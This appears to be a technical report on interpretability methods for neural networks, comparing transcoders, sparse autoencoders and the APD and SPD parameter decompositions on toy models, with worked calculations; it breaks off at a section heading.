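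The same researchers studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They found a yes-or-no property about position spread over at least ten latents, most of which were active on separate small sets of prompts with no apparent theme. The split might reflect a real distinction in the model if those latents affected its behaviour differently, but Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they did.

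Real language models also have similar circles in two-dimensional parts of their activations, on which days of the week, months and years lie. A dictionary can cover such a circle with many latents instead of using two directions that span it. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B, in which five dictionary designs levelled off only with far more latents than the representations had dimensions.

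The amount of splitting also depends on what the dictionary has to reproduce. In one 2024 comparison of sparse autoencoders, a dictionary that reconstructed activations used 593 latents for a cluster around a single direction with high variance. Another dictionary, trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations, used two. Replacing the values along that direction at positions after the first token with values from other inputs barely changed the output, so the first dictionary had evidently used hundreds of latents for variation that had very little effect on what the model produced.

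Larger dictionaries find some things that smaller ones miss. Leask and colleagues (2025) took the latents in a larger dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, which reduced its squared error by about 10%. But they also trained a dictionary of 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder vectors of another dictionary, and it explained about 55% of the vectors' variance using around four latents per vector. A latent in a large dictionary may therefore be a combination of several more general ones.

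A related failure, absorption, changes what the latents mean without changing their number or the reconstruction. Suppose the word "short" activates one latent for words beginning with S and another for the word itself. The dictionary can use one fewer active latent if the decoder vector for "short" includes the "begins with S" direction and the general latent stays inactive. Shi and colleagues found an example in a dictionary trained on Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S was inactive on "short". Removing the latent for "short" lowered the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did.

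In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of latents in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size, which they attributed to feature splitting. But Shabalin and Piotrowski state that feature splitting and absorption don't appear in their transcoders by default. They trained pairs of transcoders from different random starting points and counted the latents that had a close match in the other run. With 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a match. Increasing the dictionary about 30-fold, to a million latents, raised that number to only 22,000.

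So the remaining latents may not be fragments of real features. In one of the two training set-ups, with about 262,000 latents, the latents that didn't match a neuron tended to stay close to their random starting directions (median cosine 0.48). When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder vectors to neuron directions, the share of latents resembling a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The number of latents in a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of parts in the layer.

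In most of their configurations, more than half of the reproducible latents matched single neurons. A purely linear layer has no neurons inside it, so its weights contain no comparable units for latents to match. A reproducible set of latents for such a layer would have to come from the data.

### Designs that change the count

The simplest way to stop a transcoder from splitting a linear map is to give it a linear map of its own. We can add a trainable matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

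```
TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + W_skip x + b_dec
```

If the layer is linear, training can set W_skip to the layer's matrix and leave all the latents at zero, so that the transcoder describes the layer as one map with no features. The reconstruction and sparsity losses are then both zero, and no solution with an active latent can have a lower total loss.

This result is no more informative about the network than the large dictionary was. Using the bypass isn't penalized, so it would also absorb an identity matrix that carries ten sparse, perpendicular features, even though that matrix splits cleanly into ten pieces. A transcoder with a bypass would yield one map in both cases. The design is more useful for MLPs, where the bypass can handle the linear part of the computation and the latents can describe the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a bypass in a different kind of replacement, which kept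 only the most active neurons of each MLP. Adding the bypass and other terms reduced the reconstruction error but didn't bring the model's predictions closer to the original's.

Another design, the mixture of linear transforms, replaces single latents with small linear maps:

```
output = g₁(x) U₁V₁ᵀx + g₂(x) U₂V₂ᵀx + …
```

Each U_tV_tᵀ is a low-rank matrix, and each g_t(x) is a gate that is zero on most inputs. Shi and colleagues trace the idea to a 2025 report by Lindsey and others, who noticed that a transcoder describes addition as a lookup table, with one latent for each sum. A linear map can treat many inputs the same way, so it may describe the computation with fewer parts. The report presents the method as preliminary.

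On the circle, one transform of rank two copies every input exactly. For wider layers, whether one transform is enough depends on the rank each transform may have. A layer that copies a thousand numbers needs at least a hundred transforms of rank ten. If the inputs use every direction, all hundred must be active every time, even though the gates are meant to activate only a few at a time. So this design can recover a linear map as one part only if the rank limit is at least the rank of the map.

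Cross-layer transcoders address a different kind of overcounting. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) contrasts them with per-layer transcoders, which predict the output of a single MLP. A cross-layer latent reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP and all later ones. Suppose ten consecutive layers copy the same 1,000 features. Separate transcoders would need 1,000 latents per layer, or 10,000 in total, but 1,000 cross-layer latents at the first layer can write the features to all ten outputs.

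Shi and colleagues report a similar reduction in a trained model, where cross-layer latents at the first layer replaced a chain of seven steps. They also describe a comparison of cross-layer and per-layer latents on an 18-layer model, with ten million latents in total for each type. The average path from input to output through the latents was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer latents and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The share of the paths' influence that passed only through latents, and not through terms for the remaining error, was 61% with cross-layer latents and 37% with per-layer ones.

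These transcoders still describe each copying layer by its features, and they treat ten copying steps as one. This is a convenient summary of what the network carries forward, but it omits how. In two open cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They consider the evidence preliminary but think it suggests that the links across layers don't reflect the original model's computation.

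### Properties of the input or steps of an algorithm

The case for describing a linear layer by its features is that they show what information passes through it. "Multiply everything by five" describes M completely but doesn't show whether the layer carries surnames or dates. In one layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues found a latent whose strongest direct inputs included the word fragments "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", and concluded that it responds to Polish surnames. In a blind comparison on a larger model, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents.

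Latents can also pick out information that neurons don't isolate. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the chosen transcoder latent was most active on the phrase itself, while the same was true of the chosen neuron for almost none. But they were unsure how far the original model represents the specific features that transcoders find. A transcoder can detect a phrase that is recognisable from the activations even if the model doesn't use that information.

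Braun and colleagues object to treating such a list as an account of the layer's computation. They argue that the number of connections between latents grows with the size of the dictionary, even if the layer performs a very simple operation. With 10,000 latents on each side of a layer that has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, there are 100 million possible connections but only a million weights, so most of the information about the connections must be redundant.

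Braun and colleagues use the linear layer to illustrate their view that components are better seen as steps in an algorithm than as properties of the input. They add that a network may still have learned some mechanisms that respond to one property in particular.

Braun and colleagues also think the steps could explain why features are arranged as they are. Earlier researchers had found a latent for Einstein that pointed in a similar direction to latents for physics, German topics and famous people. A dictionary lists these as separate items. Braun and colleagues suggest that the Einstein latent points partly towards physics because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to anything in that direction. They expected weight decomposition to reveal this but had not shown it.

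A feature-based account of a network can treat a linear map as a single matrix, without splitting it into features. Dunefsky and colleagues calculate how much one latent contributes to a later one by multiplying the first latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. If a linear layer W lies between them, we first multiply the decoder vector by W. They do the same with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. For a given attention strength, what a head passes on from a word is a linear function of that word's activations, so they trace features through the head using that function's matrix and don't give it latents of its own.

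## An identity matrix inside a toy model of superposition

An experiment can show how a weight decomposition treats a copying layer if we already know that the layer only copies. In the paper that introduced SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues ensured this by training small networks with an identity matrix in the middle. Goodfire's plain-language summary of the work, *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, describes the extra matrix as a deliberate challenge for APD, the earlier method.

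### The network

The starting point was the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and others introduced in 2022. It compresses a list of numbers into a shorter list and expands it again:

```
output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)
```

Each entry of x is one feature. The matrix W turns x into a hidden vector with fewer entries. Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns exchanged, turns the hidden vector back into one number per feature. The network then adds a fixed list of numbers, b, and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the mean squared difference between the output and x. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the network may represent only some of the features, in which case the columns of W for the others shrink to about zero.

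Bushnaq and colleagues trained one network with 5 features in 2 dimensions and another with 40 features in 10 dimensions. They then trained a second version of each, with an identity matrix I between the two steps:

```
output = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)
```

In the training data, each feature is present with probability 0.05, at a random strength between 0 and 1. For the smaller network, 77% of inputs are therefore empty, 20% contain one feature and about 2% contain more. For the larger network, 60% of inputs contain at least two features, so overlaps matter much more.

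The calculations below use an idealised version of the smaller network, whose trained weights will differ somewhat. (These calculations are original working, not published results.) The five columns of W are 1.20 long and 72 degrees apart, and every entry of b is −0.45:

```
W = | 1.20  0.37  −0.97  −0.97   0.37 |
    | 0     1.14   0.71  −0.71  −1.14 |
```

With these numbers, an input with one feature at strength 1 comes out unchanged.

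Bushnaq and colleagues expected SPD to find one subcomponent per feature for W and one per dimension for I, for a total of 5 + 2 = 7 in the smaller network and 40 + 10 = 50 in the larger. The counts for I can't be lower, since they equal its rank. The test is therefore whether SPD finds extra subcomponents, and whether the ones it finds are active together.

### How SPD works

SPD first gives each weight matrix a fixed number, C, of rank-one pieces with random values. In the smaller network, C was 20. Gradient descent then adjusts the pieces to lower four losses at once.

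The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the entries of the original matrices and those of the sums of their pieces. It doesn't involve any data.

The other losses depend on each piece's causal importance on a given input. Measuring it directly would mean trying every combination of ablations, so SPD trains a small network for each piece to predict it. If a is the vector that enters the matrix and the piece is u_c v_cᵀ, the steps are:

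```
reading         s_c = v_c · a
importance      g_c = clip(small network(s_c))
mask            m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c,   with r_c random between 0 and 1
masked matrix   W′  = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ
```

In the experiments on this model, each small network had 16 hidden neurons. The clipping step, a hard sigmoid, replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. A piece with importance 1 always gets the mask 1, so it stays unchanged. A piece with importance 0 gets a mask anywhere between 0 and 1.

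A clipped value doesn't respond to small changes, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues solved this by adding a slope of 0.01 in two places. When computing masks, they let importance values fall slightly below 0, since scaling an unused piece a little below zero usually does no harm. When computing the importance penalty, they let values rise slightly above 1 but not fall below 0, since negative values would lower the penalty without making the importance values sparser.

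Two reconstruction losses measure how much the masks change the network's output. For the first, SPD masks all the matrices at once and compares the output with the original network's on the same input. This comparison is noisy because every piece receives a random mask. For the second, SPD masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others unchanged, and averages the errors. If the pieces add up to the original weights, the second loss only repeats cases the first already covers, so it shouldn't change which decomposition is best.

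Without a further loss, the small networks could satisfy all of this by predicting an importance of 1 for every piece on every input. The fourth loss therefore penalises importance:

```
total = faithfulness + β₁ × (error with all matrices masked)
                     + β₂ × (error with one matrix masked at a time)
                     + β₃ × (sum of all g_c, each raised to the power p)
```

For the toy models of superposition, β₁ and β₂ were both 1. The smaller networks had β₃ = 0.003 and p = 1, and the larger ones had β₃ = 0.0001 and p = 2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any positive β₃ would make the desired decomposition the best one if there were no noise and inactive mechanisms had no effect at all.

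None of the four losses penalises the size of the pieces. An importance of 0.95 only means that we can shrink the piece by anywhere from 0 to 5% without much effect. APD does penalise the size of its parts, to keep their rank low, and its parts came out too small.

Importance is also different from how strongly a piece responds to the input. In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues measure this response by subcomponent activation, which is the reading v_c·a multiplied by the length of u_c. A piece can have a large activation and no importance if a later step cancels its effect.

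### One input through a training step

Suppose training is partly complete, and W already has one piece per feature, with correct importance values. The identity matrix is the sum of a horizontal piece, which reads and writes (1, 0), and a vertical piece, which reads and writes (0, 1). Its other 18 pieces are zero. The input contains feature two at strength 1.

The original network computes Wx = (0.37, 1.14), and the identity matrix leaves this unchanged. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives 0.45, 1.45, 0.45, −1.17 and −1.17. The network then adds −0.45 to each and applies the ReLU, so the output is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

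In the decomposed network, the horizontal piece has a reading of 0.37 and the vertical piece has a reading of 1.14. Suppose the pieces' small networks predict importances of 1 and 0.5. The second prediction is too low, since the output for this input depends heavily on the vertical piece. If the random number for that piece is 0.2, its mask is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The masked identity matrix passes on (0.37, 0.69), and the output for feature two falls from 1 to 0.48. The other four outputs stay at zero.

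The mean squared error over the five outputs is about 0.055 for this random number, and about 0.029 on average over all random numbers. Raising the importance from 0.5 to 1 would remove this error and add only 0.0015 to the importance penalty. Since the mask is a smooth function of the importance, gradient descent can use the error's gradient through the mask to raise the importance that the small network predicts. It also adjusts the pieces, while the faithfulness loss keeps their sum close to the identity.

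The same step lowers the importance of a piece that an input doesn't need. On this input, the piece of W for feature four has a reading of zero, so its mask doesn't affect the output. Lowering its importance therefore reduces the penalty without causing any error.

### Why the masks are random

If SPD used the importance values as masks, the small networks could perform part of the computation by selecting pieces, like the switches in the three-feature example. In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the method could then replace a two-piece mechanism with many specialised pieces in the same plane and mark only one as important at a time.

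For the idealised network, such a decomposition of I has five pieces vᵢvᵢᵀ, where v₁ to v₅ are the five columns of W scaled to length one. These pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity. To satisfy the faithfulness loss, the method could add two more pieces that sum to −1.5 times the identity and give them an importance of zero on every input.

With importance values as masks, each single-feature input would need one piece instead of two, and its output would be perfect. Random masks add the unwanted pieces back at random strengths. On average their effects cancel exactly, because the extra feature pieces add 0.75 times the hidden vector and the two correcting pieces subtract the same amount. But they don't cancel on any single draw, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.56 times the length of the hidden vector. The reconstruction losses are therefore high, and this solution performs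 worse than the two-piece one.

Random masks also cause training to shrink spare pieces to almost nothing. A spare piece with an importance of zero still gets a random mask, so it disturbs the output unless it reads or writes directions that don't matter.

### What SPD found

In the smaller network, five of the 20 pieces available for W each matched one column, and two of the pieces available for I summed to the identity. The rest were negligible. In the larger network, Bushnaq and colleagues report 40 pieces for W and ten for I.

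They scored the pieces of W in two ways. For each column of W, they found the piece whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction, and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means that the directions match. They also divided the length of that piece's column by the length of W's column, and averaged the ratios.

| Network | Pieces found for W | Pieces found for I | Direction score for W | Length ratio for W |
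|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | no such matrix | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| The same with I | 5 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | no such matrix | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| The same with I | 40 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.031 |

For comparison, APD had a length ratio of about 0.9 on the two networks without an identity matrix.

The direction score can miss that a piece responds to more than one feature. Suppose a piece contains the right vector in column one and a third of that vector in column two. It still scores 1 for column one, although it also responds to feature two. The published plots rule this out for the smaller network with I, since they show only one direction for each of the five pieces.

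Neither score covers the identity matrix, and applying them to it would be misleading. Consider these two pieces:

```
| 1  0 |  =  | 0.5  0.5 |  +  |  0.5  −0.5 |
| 0  1 |     | 0.5  0.5 |     | −0.5   0.5 |
```

The two pieces add up to the identity exactly, yet both scores would be 0.71 because neither piece has a column that points along an axis. Better evidence would be the distance between the sum of the pieces and the identity, and a record of which pieces are important on which inputs.

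The paper plots the pieces and their sum for the two-dimensional identity matrix, but for the ten-dimensional one it states the result without a plot or score. The *SPD paper report*, an online record of the runs, has a section on this network. Its guide to the figures describes plots of each piece's importance when a single input feature is active at strength 0.75, which could help show whether the ten pieces are active together. For the 40-feature network without an identity matrix, the record lists 200 available pieces. The claim of ten pieces therefore rests mainly on a statement by the method's developers, though their code is public and the networks are small enough for others to repeat the experiment with little compute.

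There is less evidence about APD. Bushnaq and colleagues write that it fails to learn the right mechanisms in this model and that the new models were unmanageably difficult for it, but they give no scores. They offer general reasons for APD's fragility, including that researchers must specify in advance how many parts to use per input, but don't show which of these reasons applies here.

### Why W splits by feature and the identity does not

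The same five features pass through W and I, but in different forms. Each feature enters W as a separate entry of x, so the features' directions are perpendicular. The piece for feature one depends only on the first entry, so it returns zero on an input without feature one. SPD could also have split W into two pieces, since W has rank two, but most single-feature inputs would then need both. With five pieces, each single-feature input needs only one, so the five-piece split has the lower penalty.

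W maps the features into a plane before they reach I. Five directions in a plane can't be linearly independent, so the condition for a clean split fails. If we scale the five pieces vᵢvᵢᵀ so that they add up to I, each returns only two fifths of its own feature. When feature one has strength 1, its piece alone would give 0.58 after Wᵀ instead of 1.45, and the output would be 0.13 instead of 1. Recovering the feature at full strength therefore requires the other pieces too.

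The same overlapping features enter Wᵀ, but it still splits into its five rows, as R did in the three-feature example, because each row writes to its own output unit. When the input is feature one, the rows for features two and five produce 0.45 each, which the bias and the ReLU reduce to zero. If we remove either row, its unit receives only the bias of −0.45 and still outputs zero, so these rows are clearly active on this input but not important to the output.

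The pieces of I, by contrast, write into a shared plane that every output unit reads from, and the ReLU can't restore any signal we remove there.

### Two pieces that are not features

It would be a mistake to look for a meaning in each of the two pieces of I. We can write any sum of rank-one pieces as UVᵀ, where the columns of U are the directions that the pieces write and the columns of V are the directions that they read. For any invertible matrix A,

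```
UVᵀ = (UA)(A⁻¹Vᵀ)
```

because A and A⁻¹ cancel. The right-hand side is a different set of pieces with the same sum. For the identity matrix, U can be any invertible matrix at all, and Vᵀ is then its inverse. The pieces don't even have to be perpendicular:

```
| 1  0 |  =  | 1  −1 |  +  | 0  1 |
| 0  1 |     | 0   0 |     | 0  1 |
```

Here the first piece writes (1, 0) and reads (1, −1), and the second writes (1, 1) and reads (0, 1). In two dimensions, we can choose both writing directions freely, which gives two adjustable angles. In ten dimensions, the ten writing directions have 90 adjustable numbers, but the pieces always add up to the same matrix.

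If every piece has an importance of 1 on an input, all the masks are 1 and the masked matrix is I, whatever A we chose. The reconstruction errors, the importance penalty and the faithfulness loss are then the same for every choice. The trained pieces depend partly on the random starting values, and a second run could produce a different pair without either being wrong, so we can interpret only the sum of the pieces.

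Singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. It requires the reading directions to be perpendicular to one another, requires the same of the writing directions, and gives each piece a stretch factor called its singular value. The pieces are unique if the singular values all differ, but those of an identity matrix are all 1, so any set of perpendicular directions is equally valid. Requiring perpendicular directions only halves the number of adjustable quantities, from 2 to 1 in two dimensions and from 90 to 45 in ten.

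SVD would be no better for W in the idealised network. The five columns of W are evenly spread, so both of its singular values are 1.90, and SVD would return two pieces with arbitrary directions, whereas SPD returns five meaningful ones. Bushnaq and colleagues liken VPD to an SVD that can return more pieces than the rank of the matrix and that groups parts of the matrix by their effects later in the network.

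### How many pieces each input needs

Bushnaq and colleagues expected almost all the pieces of I to be important on every input. Whether that is accurate depends on how the pieces happen to be aligned. We can choose the two pieces so that the first writes v₁ and ignores v₂, while the second writes v₂ and ignores v₁:

```
| 1  0 |  =  | 1  −0.32 |  +  | 0  0.32 |
| 0  1 |     | 0   0    |     | 0  1    |
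```

The five features, each at length one, then give these readings:

| Feature present | Reading of first piece | Reading of second piece | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.62 | −0.62 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.62 | −1 | 2 |

No other choice of two pieces does better. In a plane, each piece outputs zero along only one line of inputs, and no two of the five features lie on the same line, so each piece can be unnecessary for at most one feature. Single-feature inputs therefore need at least 1.6 pieces on average, compared with 2 if neither piece outputs zero for any feature.

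In the larger network, we can align the ten pieces with ten of the 40 features in the same way. Each of those ten features then needs one piece, while the other 30 will generally need all ten, so the average is 7.75 pieces per feature. But most training inputs contain several features, and one unaligned feature is enough to require all ten pieces. This happens on 79% of inputs. Another 13% contain no features and need no pieces.

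So "almost all" describes the larger network fairly and the smaller one more loosely. The importance penalty slightly favours the aligned pieces because they are needed less often. It can also hide a weak contribution. Suppose the pieces are horizontal and vertical, and feature two is present at strength 0.5. Removing the horizontal piece lowers the output from 0.28 to 0.21. Under random masks, the mean squared error is only about 0.0003, while an importance of 1 adds a penalty of 0.003, so marking the piece as unimportant gives a lower loss.

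The alignment affects whether the pieces count as one mechanism. With the code lengths used earlier (10 bits to name a part, 8 for each strength), the two aligned pieces take an average of 6.7 bits per training input and a single component takes 5.9. But if we name parts from a list of only 20, which takes 4.3 bits, both descriptions take about 4.6 bits. For the ten-dimensional identity matrix, ten separate pieces take 143 bits with the earlier code lengths and a single component takes 78. The larger network is therefore the clearer example of one mechanism, although there is less published evidence about it.

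### Inserting an identity matrix into a language model

Researchers can compare the decomposition of a toy model with the right answer, but they usually can't do this for a language model, which makes it hard to choose settings such as β₃. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using whatever mechanisms are already known. For example, the embedding matrix, which gives each word or word fragment its starting vector, should have one mechanism per vocabulary entry. If no mechanisms are known, researchers could add one by inserting an identity matrix at some layer of the language model, then check whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank component.

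Inserting the identity matrix leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so the check requires no retraining. The check would also show whether β₃ is too high, since a strong penalty could make SPD mark needed directions as unimportant.

Nobody appears to have published the result of such a check. The main VPD decomposition doesn't include one. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices in a four-layer language model, all of them the model's own (four attention matrices and two MLP matrices per layer).

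The result might also be harder to interpret than in the toy model. The hidden vectors of that language model have 768 entries, so a full-width identity matrix needs at least 768 subcomponents. These would form a single component only if the model used most of the directions on most inputs. If some directions carry sparse features that don't overlap with the rest, SPD should separate them, as in the earlier example with ten perpendicular features. Before treating a split identity matrix as a failure, researchers would have to check how often the model uses each direction, for instance by removing one direction at a time and measuring how often the output changes.

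## The output matrix of a network with more functions than neurons

Researchers have run APD and SPD on the same trained network and got different results for the output matrix of an MLP, the linear map that writes the neurons' values back to the rest of the network. APD divided the matrix into about 100 parts, one per feature. SPD found 50 subcomponents, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single component of rank 50.

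### The network

Braun and colleagues built the network to test APD. It has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. For each input xᵢ, the network should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ).

A fixed random matrix E turns the 100 inputs into a vector of 1,000 numbers called the residual stream. An MLP with 50 neurons reads this vector and adds its own output to it, and Eᵀ turns the result back into 100 outputs:

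```
output = Eᵀ(Ex + W_out ReLU(W_in Ex))
```

Column i of E is a unit vector in the direction of feature i in the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so EᵀE is close to the identity matrix, and the residual stream alone provides roughly xᵢ. The MLP must produce the 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons.

A simple solution would be to give 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignore the rest. Ignoring a feature that is present gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 features is about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and treated all the features about equally. For an input of 1 on feature 42, output 42 was about 1.6 instead of 2, so the MLP supplied about 0.6 of the required 1. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation because they couldn't establish whether it was the same as computation in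 superposition.

A neuron's contribution to function i can be measured by multiplying the weight with which it reads feature i by the weight with which it writes to output i. For example, a neuron that reads feature 42 with weight 0.5 and writes to output 42 with weight 0.4 contributes 0.2 to function 42. In the trained network, several neurons contribute to each function.

The features reach the two matrices in different forms. They enter W_in along 100 linearly independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so W_in meets the condition from the two-by-two example and can be split cleanly into 100 pieces, even though its rank is at most 50.

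W_out fails the same condition. It receives only the 50 neuron values, in which the features' 100 patterns can't be linearly independent, and no nonlinear step follows it. (This argument and the calculations below are original to this report unless a source is named.) If we divide W_out into 100 rank-one parts that each write only their own feature's output, the parts produce on average half of that output. For the parts to produce all of it and still add up to W_out, at least some would need a higher rank, with extra terms to correct the sum.

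### How APD works

In this experiment, W_in and W_out had 50,000 weights each, so APD's 130 full-size components had 13 million entries in total. Braun and colleagues gave APD more than 100 components because some tend to become permanently inactive during training. APD uses the same faithfulness loss as SPD.

For each input, APD estimates how much the output depends on each component. It takes the gradient of each output with respect to the original weights, which measures how fast the output changes as each weight changes, and combines it with the component's entries:

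```
effect on output o:   e_o = sum over all weights of (gradient × component's entry)
attribution:          A   = √(average of e_o² over all outputs)
```

This only approximates removing the component. Suppose one neuron produces the output w_out × w_in × x, with all three numbers equal to 1. If a component contains both weights, the estimated effect is 1 + 1 = 2, although removing it lowers the output by only 1. If a component contains just one of the weights, the estimate is 1, which is correct. In this network, the estimate therefore favours components that combine a piece of the input matrix with a piece of the output matrix.

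APD next selects the components with the highest attributions, runs the network with only those and compares its output with the original network's. It selects a fixed average of k components per input, here 1.28. The average is taken over a whole batch, so for 2,048 inputs APD selects 2,621 components in total, and some inputs get more than others. In this experiment, training also penalised differences in the neurons' values between the two networks, since the selected components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

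The last loss encourages low rank. It raises each singular value of an active component's matrices to the power 0.9 and adds up the results. A matrix with two singular values of 1 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with a single singular value of 1.41 has the same sum of squared entries but a penalty of 1.37. But the loss also falls if the component shrinks. Multiplying every singular value by 0.9 lowers the loss by about 9%.

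### Two decompositions of the same weights

| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Parts available | 130 components covering both matrices | 100 subcomponents for each matrix |
| Input matrix | 100 parts, one per feature | 100 subcomponents, one per feature |
| Output matrix | about 100 parts, roughly one per feature | 50 subcomponents, interpreted as one component of rank 50 |
| Number active on an input | fixed on average before training | learned, with a penalty on importance |

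APD's answer for the output matrix contradicts the prediction by Braun and colleagues of a single component for a linear map.

Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure whether W_out contained one mechanism per function or was a single mechanism, like the identity matrix they had inserted into the toy model of superposition. After running SPD, they concluded that it was a single mechanism and that APD's answer was wrong.

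The methods agree on the input matrix, but SPD had only 100 subcomponents available there, so it couldn't have found more. The count matters less than the fact that each subcomponent matched a different feature.

### The evidence for 100 parts

For each feature, Braun and colleagues found an APD component that used the same neurons as the original network, but with smaller contributions. They then tested the components by ablating half of them in each run. In some runs they kept the components for the features present in the input, and in others the half they removed included those components.

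When feature 42 was the only feature present, removing unrelated components changed the output only slightly. On inputs from the training data, removing the relevant components greatly increased the error, but removing unrelated ones did not.

In both kinds of run, however, the errors formed two peaks instead of one. Braun and colleagues attribute this to components that partly handle a second feature. If such a component is removed when its second feature is present, the error is high even though that feature's own component remains. In runs that remove the feature's own component, keeping the one that partly handles it can partly make up for the loss.

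The test is weaker evidence about the output matrix than about the input matrix. Each APD component contains pieces of both, and removing the input piece alone would stop the component's feature from reaching the neurons, so the large errors would appear however we divided W_out. The small errors are more relevant, since they show that the network can usually do without many of the other output pieces. But the test removed components completely and at random, which is easier to pass than a test that removes them partially and in the worst combination.

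### The evidence for one component

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the network on inputs with one feature active at strength 0.75 and plotted the importance of every subcomponent. In the input matrix, each feature made one subcomponent important. In the output matrix, a single feature made many of the 50 subcomponents important, and the subcomponents didn't correspond to particular features. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore grouped all 50 into one component.

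They also point out that SPD's components don't partly handle second features and that SPD's neuron contributions match the original network's much better than APD's. But the two methods' contributions are calculated differently. APD's multiply the input piece of a component by that component's own output piece, while SPD's multiply one subcomponent of W_in by the sum of all the subcomponents of W_out. If an APD component shrinks to 0.9 of its proper size in both matrices, its contributions fall to 0.81 of theirs. Shrinkage in a single output subcomponent wouldn't appear in SPD's figures as long as the sum is right. The close match is therefore good evidence for SPD's split of the input matrix, but it can't show whether the output matrix is one component or many.

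### A budget with no room for a permanent part

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen k. An input contains one active feature on average, so a budget of k = 1.28 components per input allows little more than one component per feature. If the output matrix were its own component, an input with one feature would need two components, one to read the feature and one to write the result. It needs only one if a single component does both. Setting the budget by the number of active features therefore favors components that both read a single feature and write its result.

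About 63% of inputs contain at least one feature and would need the shared output component, so the average requirement would be 1 + 0.63 = 1.63 components, well above the budget of 1.28. But this assumes that negative inputs, whose ReLU is zero, need components too. If the neurons also stay at zero for these inputs, only positive features count, and the requirement falls to 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89, which is within the budget.

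So the budget may not be the whole explanation. The rank penalty also works against a shared component. It applies to all 50 singular values on every input that uses the component, while a component for one feature may need only one singular value per matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report running APD with a larger k, which would help separate the two causes.

The budget caused problems even for the components that APD did find. Braun and colleagues set it to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than active components. Most batches therefore had more active components than they needed, and APD spread the computation for some features over several components. When they allowed only one component on inputs with one feature, the errors for those spread-out features were large. Lowering the budget to 1 reduced the spreading but left more components that each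 handled two features completely.

They may also have set the budget higher than their own reasoning required. Their explanation assumes batches of 256 inputs, but the listed training settings use batches of 2,048. The number of features per input varies less over a larger batch, so a budget of about 1.1 would have given the same margin of safety.

### Raising the importance coefficient

SPD doesn't need a budget, but its answer depends on β₃, the coefficient of the importance penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD with several values and compared the importance plots:

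- With β₃ too low, a single feature makes many subcomponents of the input matrix important.
- With an intermediate value, each feature has one subcomponent in the input matrix, and the output matrix has 50 in total.
- With β₃ too high, the output matrix splits into roughly one subcomponent per feature, many of which also have a small importance for other features. The main importance values fall far below 1, and the reconstruction losses are high.

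So SPD can also produce something like APD's answer, and an idealised calculation shows why. Suppose the 100 patterns of neuron values are evenly spread in 50 dimensions, W_out treats all directions equally, and losing one feature's output completely would add s² to the reconstruction loss. If all 50 subcomponents are fully important, the output is exact and the importance penalty is 50β₃.

Suppose we use 100 subcomponents, one per feature, scaled so that they add up to W_out. If only the matching subcomponent has an importance of 1, the penalty is β₃. That subcomponent returns half the output. The others are randomly masked and supply another quarter on average, so the output is typically a quarter too small. Including the random variation, the reconstruction loss is about 0.083s². The split by feature has the lower total loss when 49β₃ exceeds 0.083s², which requires β₃ to be above about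 0.0017s².

The small importance values for other features also make sense, because the penalty in this experiment squares each value. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01β₃, so a slight importance for several other subcomponents improves the reconstruction with very little added penalty.

The poor reconstruction isn't by itself an independent reason to prefer the single component. Any penalty will damage the reconstruction if it is strong enough, and the same coefficient applies to both matrices, so we can't tell from the losses which split caused the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues give general rules for detecting an excessive β₃, including that at least some importance values should reach 1 on most inputs. These rules don't refer to the output matrix, so using them doesn't assume the answer. The value that gave 50 subcomponents also gave the expected result for the input matrix, which is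 further evidence for that value, although the best value needn't be the same for both matrices.

The stronger reason is that the 100 patterns aren't independent, which is true regardless of β₃ or how SPD works. This means the matrix can't be split cleanly into 100 parts, but it could still have more than one part.

### Fifty neurons as a third answer

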